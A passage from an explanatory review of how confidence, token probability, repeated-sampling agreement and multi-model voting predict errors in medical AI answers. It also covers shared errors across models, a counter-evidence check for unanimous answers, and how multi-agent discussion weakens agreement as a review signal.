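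An operator with enough cases whose answers are known can improve calibration by replacing each score with the observed rate of right answers at that score. If the majority answer in 4–1 splits is right 65% of the time, the operator can treat such answers as 65% likely to be right. This usually doesn't change how the signal ranks answers, so it can't fix a signal that ranks them poorly. The operator also needs to recheck the conversion after changing the model or the type of case.

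### The early result for repeated sampling

In an early medical comparison from 2024, consistency across repeated samples predicted wrong answers better than stated confidence or token probability did. Researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 open-ended patient scenarios from licensing exams, *New England Journal of Medicine* case reports and a set inspired by hospital cases. They ran each scenario 15 times to measure consistency, and physicians graded the answers.

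One measure of consistency was GPT-4's count of how many answers matched the most common one, which gave AUROCs of 0.66–0.74. The other was the similarity between lists of numbers representing each answer's meaning. This gave AUROCs of 0.68–0.79, but the similarity scores clustered between 0.8 and 1.0, so they were poorly calibrated. GPT-4's counts were closer to the observed accuracy.

Other signals sometimes predicted errors better than repeated sampling did. Stated confidence best predicted which of Llama 3's diagnoses were wrong, and token probability best predicted which of Llama 2's treatment choices were wrong. Nearly all the signals worked better for diagnoses than for treatment choices. With GPT-4, the best consistency score had an AUROC of 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.71 for treatment.

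Bentegeac and colleagues found a much stronger result for token probability on multiple-choice questions. They gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US licensing exam and compared the probability of the chosen letter with the confidence the model stated. Token probability ranked the answers better for all nine. These are the AUROCs for five of them:

| Model | Stated confidence | Token probability |
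|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The answer format probably explains much of the difference from the 2024 comparison. A multiple-choice letter is a single token, so its probability covers the whole answer, while the probability of a free-text diagnosis is spread over several tokens and possible wordings. Bentegeac and colleagues did not test repeated sampling, which they considered too slow and expensive for clinical use, so their results do not show that token probability is better than vote share.

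The gap between 0.70 and 0.87 is large for a review rule. Based on its results, GPT-4o would get about 110 of 1,000 questions wrong. With the best threshold for token probability, a clinician would review about 280 answers, including 96 of the errors, and the other 14 errors would go out unreviewed. With the best threshold for stated confidence, the clinician would review about 380 answers, and 29 errors would go out unreviewed. Both results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions they used to measure performance.

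Bentegeac and colleagues could not test token probability on Claude or Gemini, because neither gave users access to it at the time. It was also a weaker signal for small models on exam questions from mainland China, where the AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b.

Stated confidence was also a poor signal of error on another exam. *Performance of the Large Language Models* tested Sider Fusion, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3 on 237 questions from the Chinese nurse licensing exam. The models gave 224 wrong answers in total and rated their confidence at 8 or higher on 206 of them. Reviewing only answers rated below 8 would have caught 18 of the 224 errors.

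### Five signals on 94 ultrasound cases

Han and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, with three reasoning models and the older GPT-4o. They took 94 multiple-choice cases from the website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had images and a short description of the patient, and each model answered it 20 times at a temperature of 1. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
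|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, first run | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence, average | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Scaled entropy | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Vote share | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Top Weighted Score | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The hybrid score was the only signal that did significantly better than guessing for all four models, and it had the highest AUROC for three of them. For Claude, the confidence it stated in the first run had a higher AUROC than any signal that needed 20 runs. For Gemini, first-run confidence performed about as well as guessing. An operator therefore can't assume that a signal chosen for one model will work for another, even if both are recent.

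The differences within each column are less certain than they look. With only 94 cases, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's hybrid score ran from 0.73 to 0.92, and the interval for its vote share ran from 0.68 to 0.90. The researchers also used the first stated confidence to predict errors in the first answer, but the vote share to predict errors in the majority answer. Claude's first answers were right in 49% of cases and its majority answers in 55%, so the two signals were tested on partly different errors.

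Vote share and scaled entropy gave almost the same results. Entropy also captures how the minority answers were spread, but that made little difference here, which is a practical reason to prefer vote share, the simpler score.

The hybrid was also the best-calibrated signal for GPT-5 and Claude, with expected calibration errors of 0.10 and 0.19. Its formula may partly explain this. When a model's answers are unanimous but its stated confidence is 85%, the vote share is 1 and the hybrid score is 0.85. These models were right in only about half to three-quarters of the cases, so a lower score was often closer to their actual accuracy.

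Running each case 20 times is slow and expensive, particularly with reasoning models. Han and colleagues found that each model's consistency was about the same with 5 runs as with 20, so fewer may be enough. Taking the majority answer across runs significantly raised accuracy only for Claude, from 49% to 55%.

### Withholding the least certain half

Eryılmaz and colleagues tested entropy on tasks that vary more in difficulty and format. They asked open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers, each question ten times. They then measured how much accuracy would rise if the system answered only the half of the questions with the lowest entropy:

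| Dataset | Task | AUROC | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where emergency patients go next, such as home or a ward | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

All four gains were larger than those from withholding the same number of answers at random. But coverage is only 50%, so clinicians would have to handle half the cases. If the released half is 10.2 points more accurate than the whole, the withheld half must be 10.2 points less accurate, a gap of about 20 points. For the emergency patients, the gap is under 9 points, so a clinician who reviewed the withheld cases would find errors only slightly more often than in the released ones.

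On LongHealth, the models' average agreement across repeated runs was 0.94 when the answer was right and 0.77 when it was wrong, but on MIMIC-IV-ED the figures were 0.83 and 0.79. The models repeated many of their wrong answers on the emergency cases in MIMIC-IV-ED, and disagreement between runs cannot detect an error that all the runs share.

For these models, the same ten samples were more useful for deciding which answers to review than for correcting them. Taking a majority vote changed accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Eryılmaz and colleagues also tried 12 prompting techniques, including ones that told the models to work in steps or check their answers. Of 176 comparisons with a simpler prompt, 52 showed a significant improvement and 54 a significant decline.

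### Disagreement in record extraction

Researchers who extract data from records have long used disagreement to decide what to check. Two people fill in the same fields independently, and a more senior person settles the differences. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) used this method to create the reference answers for 400 German cancer imaging reports.

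The two human coders agreed on 96.6% of the items about whether cancer had spread to a particular part of the body, but on only 76.2% of those about response to treatment. On the 300 test reports, the most accurate model, gpt-oss-120b, was also less accurate on treatment response (78.3%) than on spread (97.6%). Before any model is in use, human disagreement on a sample of records can therefore help an operator identify fields that will need more review.

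High agreement is less informative when one answer is very common. In 2,441 of the 2,634 test items, the cancer had not spread to the site in question. Two programs that always answered "absent" would agree every time and be right 93% of the time, but they would miss every patient whose cancer had spread. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance.

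Low agreement can also be misleading if the program compares exact words. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) had four models extract details of brain stimulation from the registry entries of 67 Parkinson's disease trials. Where the entry named a brain target, pairs of models gave the same wording only 48.6% of the time. One might write "M1" and another "primary motor cortex", which are two names for the same place.

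After Young and colleagues used a fixed list to match synonyms, agreement on those trials rose to 93.9%. Across all 67 trials, agreement was 97.0% and the models' average accuracy was 95.5%. With exact matching, a review rule would have sent about half of these comparisons to a person, nearly all because of differences in wording. The synonym list removed most of that work, but it could not help find the one trial in which all four models missed an implanted device.

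### When the record is unclear or wrong

Some records don't contain a definite answer. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework*, used nine models to read head scan reports for signs of bleeding. Two radiologists checked 1,726 of the reports and judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. The share in ordinary practice may be lower, because the researchers mainly checked reports where the models' majority answer conflicted with the result from a separate tool that had analysed the scan. If models disagree about such a report, a reviewer may need to look at the scan itself.

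A model may also misjudge how certain a reported finding is. Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, asked GPT-4o to grade ten findings in each of 100 reports on a five-step scale from certainly absent to certainly present. It matched the human grade for 893 of 980 certain findings, but for only 7 of the 20 graded unlikely, possible or likely. Twenty findings graded by one person are too few for a precise error rate, but the gap is large.

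Repeated sampling would have flagged few findings in the same study. In a separate yes-or-no task, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all three runs for 97.6% of data points, even at a temperature of 1. Many of its errors came from unclear definitions, which rerunning the same prompt would not have clarified. For example, without written guidelines, it counted calcified plaques as a narrowed artery. Adding guidelines to the prompt raised the share of reported findings that were correct from 83% to 95% in the 100 reports.

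In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) used a model to read heart scan reports and place each artery in one of six categories of narrowing. Compared with radiologists who read the same text, the model was wrong for 110 of 1,077 arteries, usually by one category. Even a correct extraction can repeat an error in the report itself.

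The best predictor of these errors was the token margin at the point where the model was least certain. The odds of an error rose about fourfold when this margin fell by one standard deviation, and by a factor of 1.6 when stated confidence fell by one standard deviation. Adding the margin to a prediction based on the artery, its narrowing and the patient's calcium deposits raised the AUROC by 0.06, from about 0.81.

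The researchers compared the extracted results with later angiograms, which show the inside of the arteries more reliably. The margin did not significantly improve predictions of when the two would conflict. Radiologists had checked the extraction for 42 of the arteries where they conflicted, and the model had extracted the report correctly in 38. A clinician who reread those 38 reports would have approved the answers, because the scan itself disagreed with the angiogram.

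### Are discordant extractions more often wrong?

To test whether agreement between models is a useful signal, researchers need to know how often answers are wrong when the models disagree, not just how accurate they are when the models agree. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* compared DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 pro on 321 exam questions. They agreed on 257, and 94.9% of those shared answers were correct, but this was not significantly better than DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on all the questions.

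*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* compares accuracy when two models agree with accuracy when they disagree. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus independently extracted the same fields from published clinical trials. In the test set, they agreed on 342 of 391 responses, and 94% of the matching answers were correct. On the 49 where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50%.

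A person who reviewed only those 49 responses would check 13% of the data and see somewhat more than half of either model's errors. Disagreement was therefore a strong sign that an answer needed checking, but about 20 errors would remain among the answers that matched. The models resolved about half of their disagreements after seeing each other's answers, though only 76% of the answers they then agreed on were right.

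Newer models can leave an even larger share of errors in answers of matching quality. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. A reviewer graded every answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect:

| Grades | Fields |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 315 |
| Both partially correct | 28 |
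| Both incorrect | 15 |
| Different grades | 26 |

In 69 fields, at least one model's answer was not fully correct, and in 43 of these both models received the same grade. Two incorrect answers can differ from each other, so comparing them directly might have flagged some of the 43. Most errors were omissions of minor details. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of fields, but the counts in its table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%.

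A system that uses three models can release an answer when any two match. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, tested this on 30 outpatient reports of people with multiple sclerosis, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and o3-mini. When every deviation from the reference counted as an error, the individual models made 52 to 60 errors, and the two-out-of-three answers contained 36. When the researchers excused differences that the report could support, such as dates less than a month apart, the error rate was 1.48%, compared with about 2% for neurologists.

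Poser and colleagues excluded fields on which no two models agreed, rather than counting them as errors. The 1.48% error rate is therefore a selective risk, and part of the improvement over single models may come from leaving out the hardest fields. In a clinic, a person would still have to fill in the excluded fields.

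## Why can every vote agree on a wrong answer?

Several votes can agree on a wrong answer because they are rarely independent. Runs of one model share the same training and case text, and different models are often trained on similar material. Whatever causes an error in one vote can therefore cause it in the rest, and reviewers who check only split votes will miss it. Eryılmaz and colleagues consider these reproducible errors the most clinically concerning.

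### From 0.1% to 10%

Suppose three voters are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they always err on the same cases, that rises to 10%, the maximum possible.

Real voters fall somewhere in between. In a simple model, something the voters share decides the answer in a fraction s of cases, so they are all right or all wrong together. In the remaining cases they err independently. Each voter is still wrong 10% of the time, and all three are wrong with probability 0.1s + 0.001(1 − s). These are the results if each case has only two possible answers, so that voters who are wrong always match:

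| Cases with a shared cause (s) | All three wrong | Unanimous | Wrong among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 73.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 78.4% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 4.1% | 83.8% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 94.6% | 8.5% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 10.0% |

Shared errors damage a review rule in two ways. At 40%, all three voters are wrong about 40 times as often as independent voters would be. The share of unanimous cases also rises from 73% to 84%, so fewer cases go to a clinician even though the voters are no more accurate.

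Researchers usually describe shared errors by their correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two voters who always err on the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two voters with error rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two voters are each wrong 10% of the time, the chance that both are wrong is 1% when the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0, 4.6% when ρ is 0.4, and 10% when ρ is 1. If one voter is wrong 10% of the time and the other 5%, the chance ranges from 0.5% when their errors are independent to at most 5%, the error rate of the better voter.

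The correlation between pairs of voters does not determine how often three or more voters are all wrong together. Three voters with 10% error rates and no correlation between any pair could all be wrong in anything from 0% to 1% of cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and recommends directly measuring how often every model fails on the same question. A vote can only choose among the answers it receives, so its accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus that rate.

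### What the votes have in common

When a model is sampled repeatedly, every run comes from the same training data. If a mistaken rule or an outdated guideline appears often in that data, every run can repeat it. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so it is hard to trace a particular wrong answer to its source.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often high-agreement answers are wrong. Graduate students sampled models from the GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to reason step by step cut the error rate among its high-agreement answers to 28%. Some of the agreement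 also came from an option's position in the list rather than its content. The errors were not sampling noise, since on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was wrong with high agreement for every student who ran it. However, these are older models and the questions are not medical.

Every vote can agree on a wrong answer when the case description omits an important fact, because all the votes are based on that description. Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, but the notes don't mention it, and five runs recommend ibuprofen for back pain. The advice is unsafe because ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on warfarin. A sixth run would probably repeat it, since it would use the same notes.

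The nearest experiment removed the right answer rather than a fact about the patient. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with one stating that there was not enough information. Some of the five models chose this option far more readily than others, and some kept choosing a wrong answer with high confidence. The researchers also warned the models that clinical details might be incomplete, but this barely affected the answers, and GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly because the researchers measured confidence, not agreement.

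**A misleading cue.** A case can look like a common disease while one detail points to another. To test this, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the 5,383 pairs of cases in *MedEinst*. One case in each pair was typical of a disease. In the other, they replaced only the decisive evidence, so the correct diagnosis was a competing disease but the rest of the case still resembled the original. They counted an error when a model diagnosed the typical case correctly but gave the same diagnosis for the altered one.

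The researchers found high rates of this error in frontier models that did well on the typical cases. In more than 35% of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning ignored the key symptom completely. The researchers tested models separately and did not measure agreement between them. However, every error they counted was a return to the original diagnosis, so any two models that made this error on the same pair gave the same wrong answer. The cases were synthetic, although physicians who checked 1,500 of the pairs judged 96% of them valid.

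An operator can also lead models to the same wrong answer by giving them all the same reference material. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 169 radiology questions. The models answered first without help and then with an identical report compiled from a radiology reference site. With the report, the median share of models that chose the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%, and average accuracy rose from 74% to 81%. Agreement grew around a right answer on 95 questions, but on 11 it grew around a wrong answer and made that answer look more certain.

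### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
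|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, gave the same wrong answer more often. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. An operator who replaces three weak models with three strong ones can therefore expect fewer errors, but when the strong models are wrong together, they may more often give the same wrong answer.

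A later test outside medicine found even closer matches. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that this would happen on only 2.3% of problems. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on just 17 problems, but the result shows that even a large and varied panel can make errors that no vote would correct.

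Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. For k models with an average error correlation φ, the effective number is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

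All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent errors. Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

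Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, reading the judgments from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method of reading the judgments it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often both models err also depends on how accurate each one is, so including a less accurate model can cancel the benefit of using different families.

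*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four panels of three models on 200 text-based radiology questions. On average, all three models in a panel chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions, and on 6.5% when they also received passages from a radiology reference site.

Giving the passages to the panel of Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-R1 made its majority vote slightly more accurate but made the remaining errors harder to find by looking for disagreement. Without the passages, the majority vote was wrong on 29 questions, and 14 of those errors were unanimous. With them, it was wrong on 26, and 18 were unanimous. A clinician who reviewed every split vote would have seen 15 of the 29 errors without the passages but only 8 of the 26 with them.

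The failures clustered in a few questions. All 34 models in the wider study missed the same two of the 200 questions, and on each of the 15 most dangerous questions, more than half the models chose an answer that could seriously harm a patient. When Wind and colleagues supplied a short explanation written by a clinician who knew the right answer, plus one distracting sentence, the same panel's unanimous errors fell to 2%. In practice, writing such an explanation requires already knowing the answer, but the result suggests that many shared errors come from missing knowledge and can be corrected with the right information.

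### Unanimous and wrong on medical exams

*Unanimously Wrong* (October 2026) examines whether anything can distinguish right answers from wrong ones when all the votes agree. The researchers used an existing question-answering system that samples eight answers from one model, each with a written explanation. If the answers differ, the system searches medical texts for evidence on the disputed point and queries the model again, for up to eight rounds. It stops as soon as all eight answers match. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

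These are the results for questions on which all eight answers matched in the first round:

| Question set | Unanimous in round one | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, that was 100 wrong answers out of 746. MedXpertQA's questions are expert-level, and the model's overall accuracy on them was close to guessing. The 79% error rate on MedXpertQA is therefore not typical of medical questions, but it shows that all eight votes can agree even when the model does little better than guess.

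Agreement at the end of the process was barely better than chance at identifying wrong answers on MedQA (AUROC 0.512), because the system keeps going until the answers match. Agreement in the first round did better, at 0.677, and a score combining 34 features of the whole process, such as how long a minority answer lasted, reached 0.696. But every measure of agreement has the same value for all 746 questions that were unanimous from the start, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The researchers therefore added two checks, together called ProbeGuard.

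### Do the reasons support one another?

The reasons check rests on the idea that a model that knows an answer will give the same explanation each time, whereas a model repeating a mistake will invent a new justification in each run. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed rule extracts the conclusion from each of the eight explanations. It looks at the last five sentences and keeps up to three that contain words such as "therefore" or "most likely".
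2. The program forms all 28 possible pairs of conclusions.
3. For each pair, a separate language model estimates how likely each conclusion is to entail the other, as in semantic entropy. The program keeps the lower of the two probabilities, so a pair scores well only if each conclusion supports the other.
4. The program averages the 28 scores. A low average means that the answers match but the reasons don't.

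Suppose eight runs all diagnose pulmonary embolism. The average will be high if every conclusion cites a swollen leg and sudden breathlessness, and lower if one cites the leg, another a heart tracing and a third the patient's age.

On its own, this check was weak, with an AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical part of MMLU-Pro. One likely reason is that votes that make the same mistake can also give the same explanation for it, as happened in a pneumonia case that the researchers describe.

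### Does the answer survive counter-evidence?

In that case, a patient who had been in hospital for a week after a stroke developed fever, a cough and a new shadow on the lung. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The explanations all relied on that pattern, and none accounted for the hospital stay.

The counter-evidence check then did the following:

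1. It told the model that all the answers agreed and asked for two to four searches that might contradict them. One of the resulting searches was about pneumonia caught in hospital by stroke patients.
2. The system ran the searches in its usual medical library and retrieved up to eight documents.
3. The model answered the question eight more times with those documents in the prompt. The instruction asked it to weigh the challenge seriously, but to change its answer only if the evidence justified it.
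4. The program calculated the *keep rate*, the share of new answers that matched the original one.

The keep rate here was 0, and all eight new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*. The documents contained nothing unusual, but the searches had brought the ignored hospital stay back into the prompt. The check is less likely to help when a fact is missing from the patient's notes, since a medical library doesn't contain that fact.

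The researchers counted an answer as flipped when the majority of the new answers no longer supported it. On MedQA, 14.0% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 4.2% of right ones. Across the three main question sets, the flip rate ranged from 14.0% to 26.5% for wrong unanimous answers and from 3.3% to 5.5% for right ones.

They also repeated the MedQA test with parts of the method removed, to find out whether the model was responding to the evidence or just to being challenged:

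| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers flipped | Right answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge | None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge | Unrelated | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | Counter-evidence | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The challenge alone changed no answers, and the counter-evidence flipped almost as many with a neutral instruction as with the challenge. The content of the documents therefore caused most of the flips.

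Flipping alone is still a poor way to choose which answers to review, because right answers are much more common than wrong ones. Of the 746 unanimous MedQA answers, about 14 wrong ones and 27 right ones flipped. A clinician who reviewed those 41 would find about a third of them wrong, compared with 13.4% of unanimous answers picked at random, but would miss the other 86 errors.

The size of the effect also depends on the model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained for medical reasoning, flipped on 15.4% of its wrong unanimous answers on MedQA and 3.7% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-8B flipped far more often, on 54.2% of wrong answers and up to 28.3% of right ones. An operator would need to measure these rates for each model before interpreting a flip.

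### How many unanimous answers could go out?

ProbeGuard uses the keep rate itself instead of a yes-or-no flip, and adds it to the score for the reasons. These are the AUROCs for unanimous answers only:

| Signal | MedQA | MMLU-Pro, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reasons check | 0.587 | 0.613 |
| Counter-evidence check | 0.642 | 0.638 |
| Both checks | 0.685 | 0.688 |

The counter-evidence check did best on MedMCQA, with an AUROC of 0.729. On MedQA, token probability alone reached 0.680, nearly as high as the two checks together, and combining all three raised the AUROC to 0.730. An operator with access to token probabilities could therefore get much of the benefit without any extra searches. The counter-evidence check also added a median of 114 seconds per question to the 72 seconds the system needed for its original answers.

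The researchers then used questions with known answers to set a release threshold, with a statistical guarantee that the error rate among released answers would stay below a chosen limit. With a limit of 15%, the system could release 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA answers, which covered about 32% of all questions in the dataset. Of the released answers, 9.0% were wrong.

If those rates held for all 746 unanimous answers, about 413 would be released, with 37 errors. A clinician would review the other 333 and find about 63 errors, roughly one in five. This is an improvement on releasing everything, but the 15% limit is loose, since the unchecked answers already met it with an error rate of 13.4%.

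When the researchers set the threshold using a larger set of 875 unanimous questions, the system could release 89.2% under the same limit. Under a stricter limit of 10%, it could release only 21.9%, with an observed error rate of 6.5%. The larger set mainly let the researchers prove that a looser threshold was acceptable, without making the checks better at finding errors.

The guarantee applies to the average across all questions, so the error rate in one specialty can exceed the limit. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of unanimous answers were wrong, about twice the overall rate, and 19.1% of the released answers were wrong despite the 15% limit. The sample contained only 42 emergency questions, but a hospital would have reason to set a separate threshold for emergencies. It would also need to set its thresholds using its own cases and reset them when its mix of patients changed, because the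 guarantee depends on future questions resembling those used to set the thresholds.

All three models in *Unanimously Wrong* have about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. A stronger model might make fewer unanimous errors, or defend its errors more persuasively against counter-evidence. The researchers tested only multiple-choice questions, not free-text answers, which a program would first have to group by meaning. The system is meant to give clinicians the challenge documents and the record of any dissent with each withheld answer, but the researchers have not tested whether clinicians find that material useful.

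## What happens to agreement when models discuss a case before voting?

Discussion makes models agree more often, but it can make their agreement almost useless for finding wrong answers. Some medical AI systems have several copies of a model play specialists who compare views before answering. Models that vote separately can already make the same mistakes because of their training or the case notes. When they read each other's answers first, one model's mistake can also spread to the rest.

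### Nine calls per question

Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect by recording every vote before and after one round of discussion. Their protocol simplifies a published system called MedAgents and calls the model nine times for each question:

1. One call names three specialists relevant to the question.
2. Three separate calls each play one specialist, analyse the question and choose an answer.
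3. One call summarises the three analyses in a report of three to five sentences, including where they agree and disagree.
4. Three calls play the specialists again. Each reads the report and the opening of its own analysis, then keeps or changes its answer.
5. One call plays a senior physician, reads the three revised positions and gives the final answer.

The researchers ran this protocol with three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used questions from MedQA and VM14K, a Vietnamese medical exam benchmark. In each setting, the final answer matched the most common revised answer on 90–99% of questions.

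### More agreement, but a weaker signal

The agents were unanimous more often after discussion in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and their unanimous answers were less often right. The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.62–0.69 to 0.54–0.57, or from 62–69 to 54–57 on the 0–100 scale that the paper uses. These are the results before and after discussion:

| Model and benchmark | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Unanimous and wrong, all questions | AUROC |
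|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 81.2% → 96.8% | 89.9% → 84.5% | 8.2% → 15.0% | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MedQA | 90.3% → 96.1% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 5.4% → 7.7% | 0.68 → 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 55.8% → 83.7% | 79.9% → 70.9% | 11.2% → 24.3% | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, VM14K | 72.3% → 94.9% | 79.8% → 72.7% | 14.6% → 25.9% | 0.65 → 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, VM14K | 79.4% → 90.8% | 76.0% → 71.7% | 19.1% → 25.7% | 0.63 → 0.55 |
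| Llama-3.1-8B, VM14K | 40.6% → 65.1% | 64.3% → 53.7% | 14.5% → 30.1% | 0.62 → 0.56 |

This loss would badly weaken a review rule. In the first section's example, the 80% of Qwen3-32B's MedQA answers with the most agreement went out unreviewed, with an error rate of 10.2%. That example used the votes cast before discussion. With the votes cast after discussion, the error rate is 15.5%, close to the 16.7% from releasing every answer unreviewed. After discussion, 96.8% of the votes are unanimous, so the rule has to pick most of the cases for review at random from among the unanimous ones.

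Discussion did not make up for this with better answers. On MedQA, taking the most common of five independent samples was more accurate than discussion for all three models, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points, although the gap for Llama-3.3-70B was not statistically significant. On VM14K, the difference was not significant for any model. Discussion also used 1.4 to 2.1 times as many tokens. The five samples were drawn at a slightly higher temperature, which may account for some of their advantage.

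### Why two unanimous votes can differ

The three agents can reach an agreement of 1.0 after discussion whether they agreed from the start or began with a two-to-one split, but their answer is less reliable if they began split. On MedQA, the final answer was right in 81–94% of cases when the agents had agreed from the start, and in 58–63% when they had been split. On VM14K, the figures were 67–80% and 42–51%.

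For Qwen3-32B on MedQA, about 968 of every 1,000 questions ended in a unanimous vote after discussion. Only about 160 of those had started with any disagreement, but they included nearly half of the roughly 150 unanimous answers that were wrong. Among answers that were unanimous after discussion, the level of agreement before discussion could still help identify errors, with an AUROC of 0.63–0.67 on MedQA.

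Unanimous votes reached through discussion were also less repeatable. When the researchers reran Qwen3-32B on MedQA with a different random seed, the answer changed for 6.7% of the votes that had been unanimous after discussion and 1.7% of those that had been unanimous before it. Some of this difference arises because discussion adds harder questions to the unanimous group.

### Dissenters switch whether they are right or wrong

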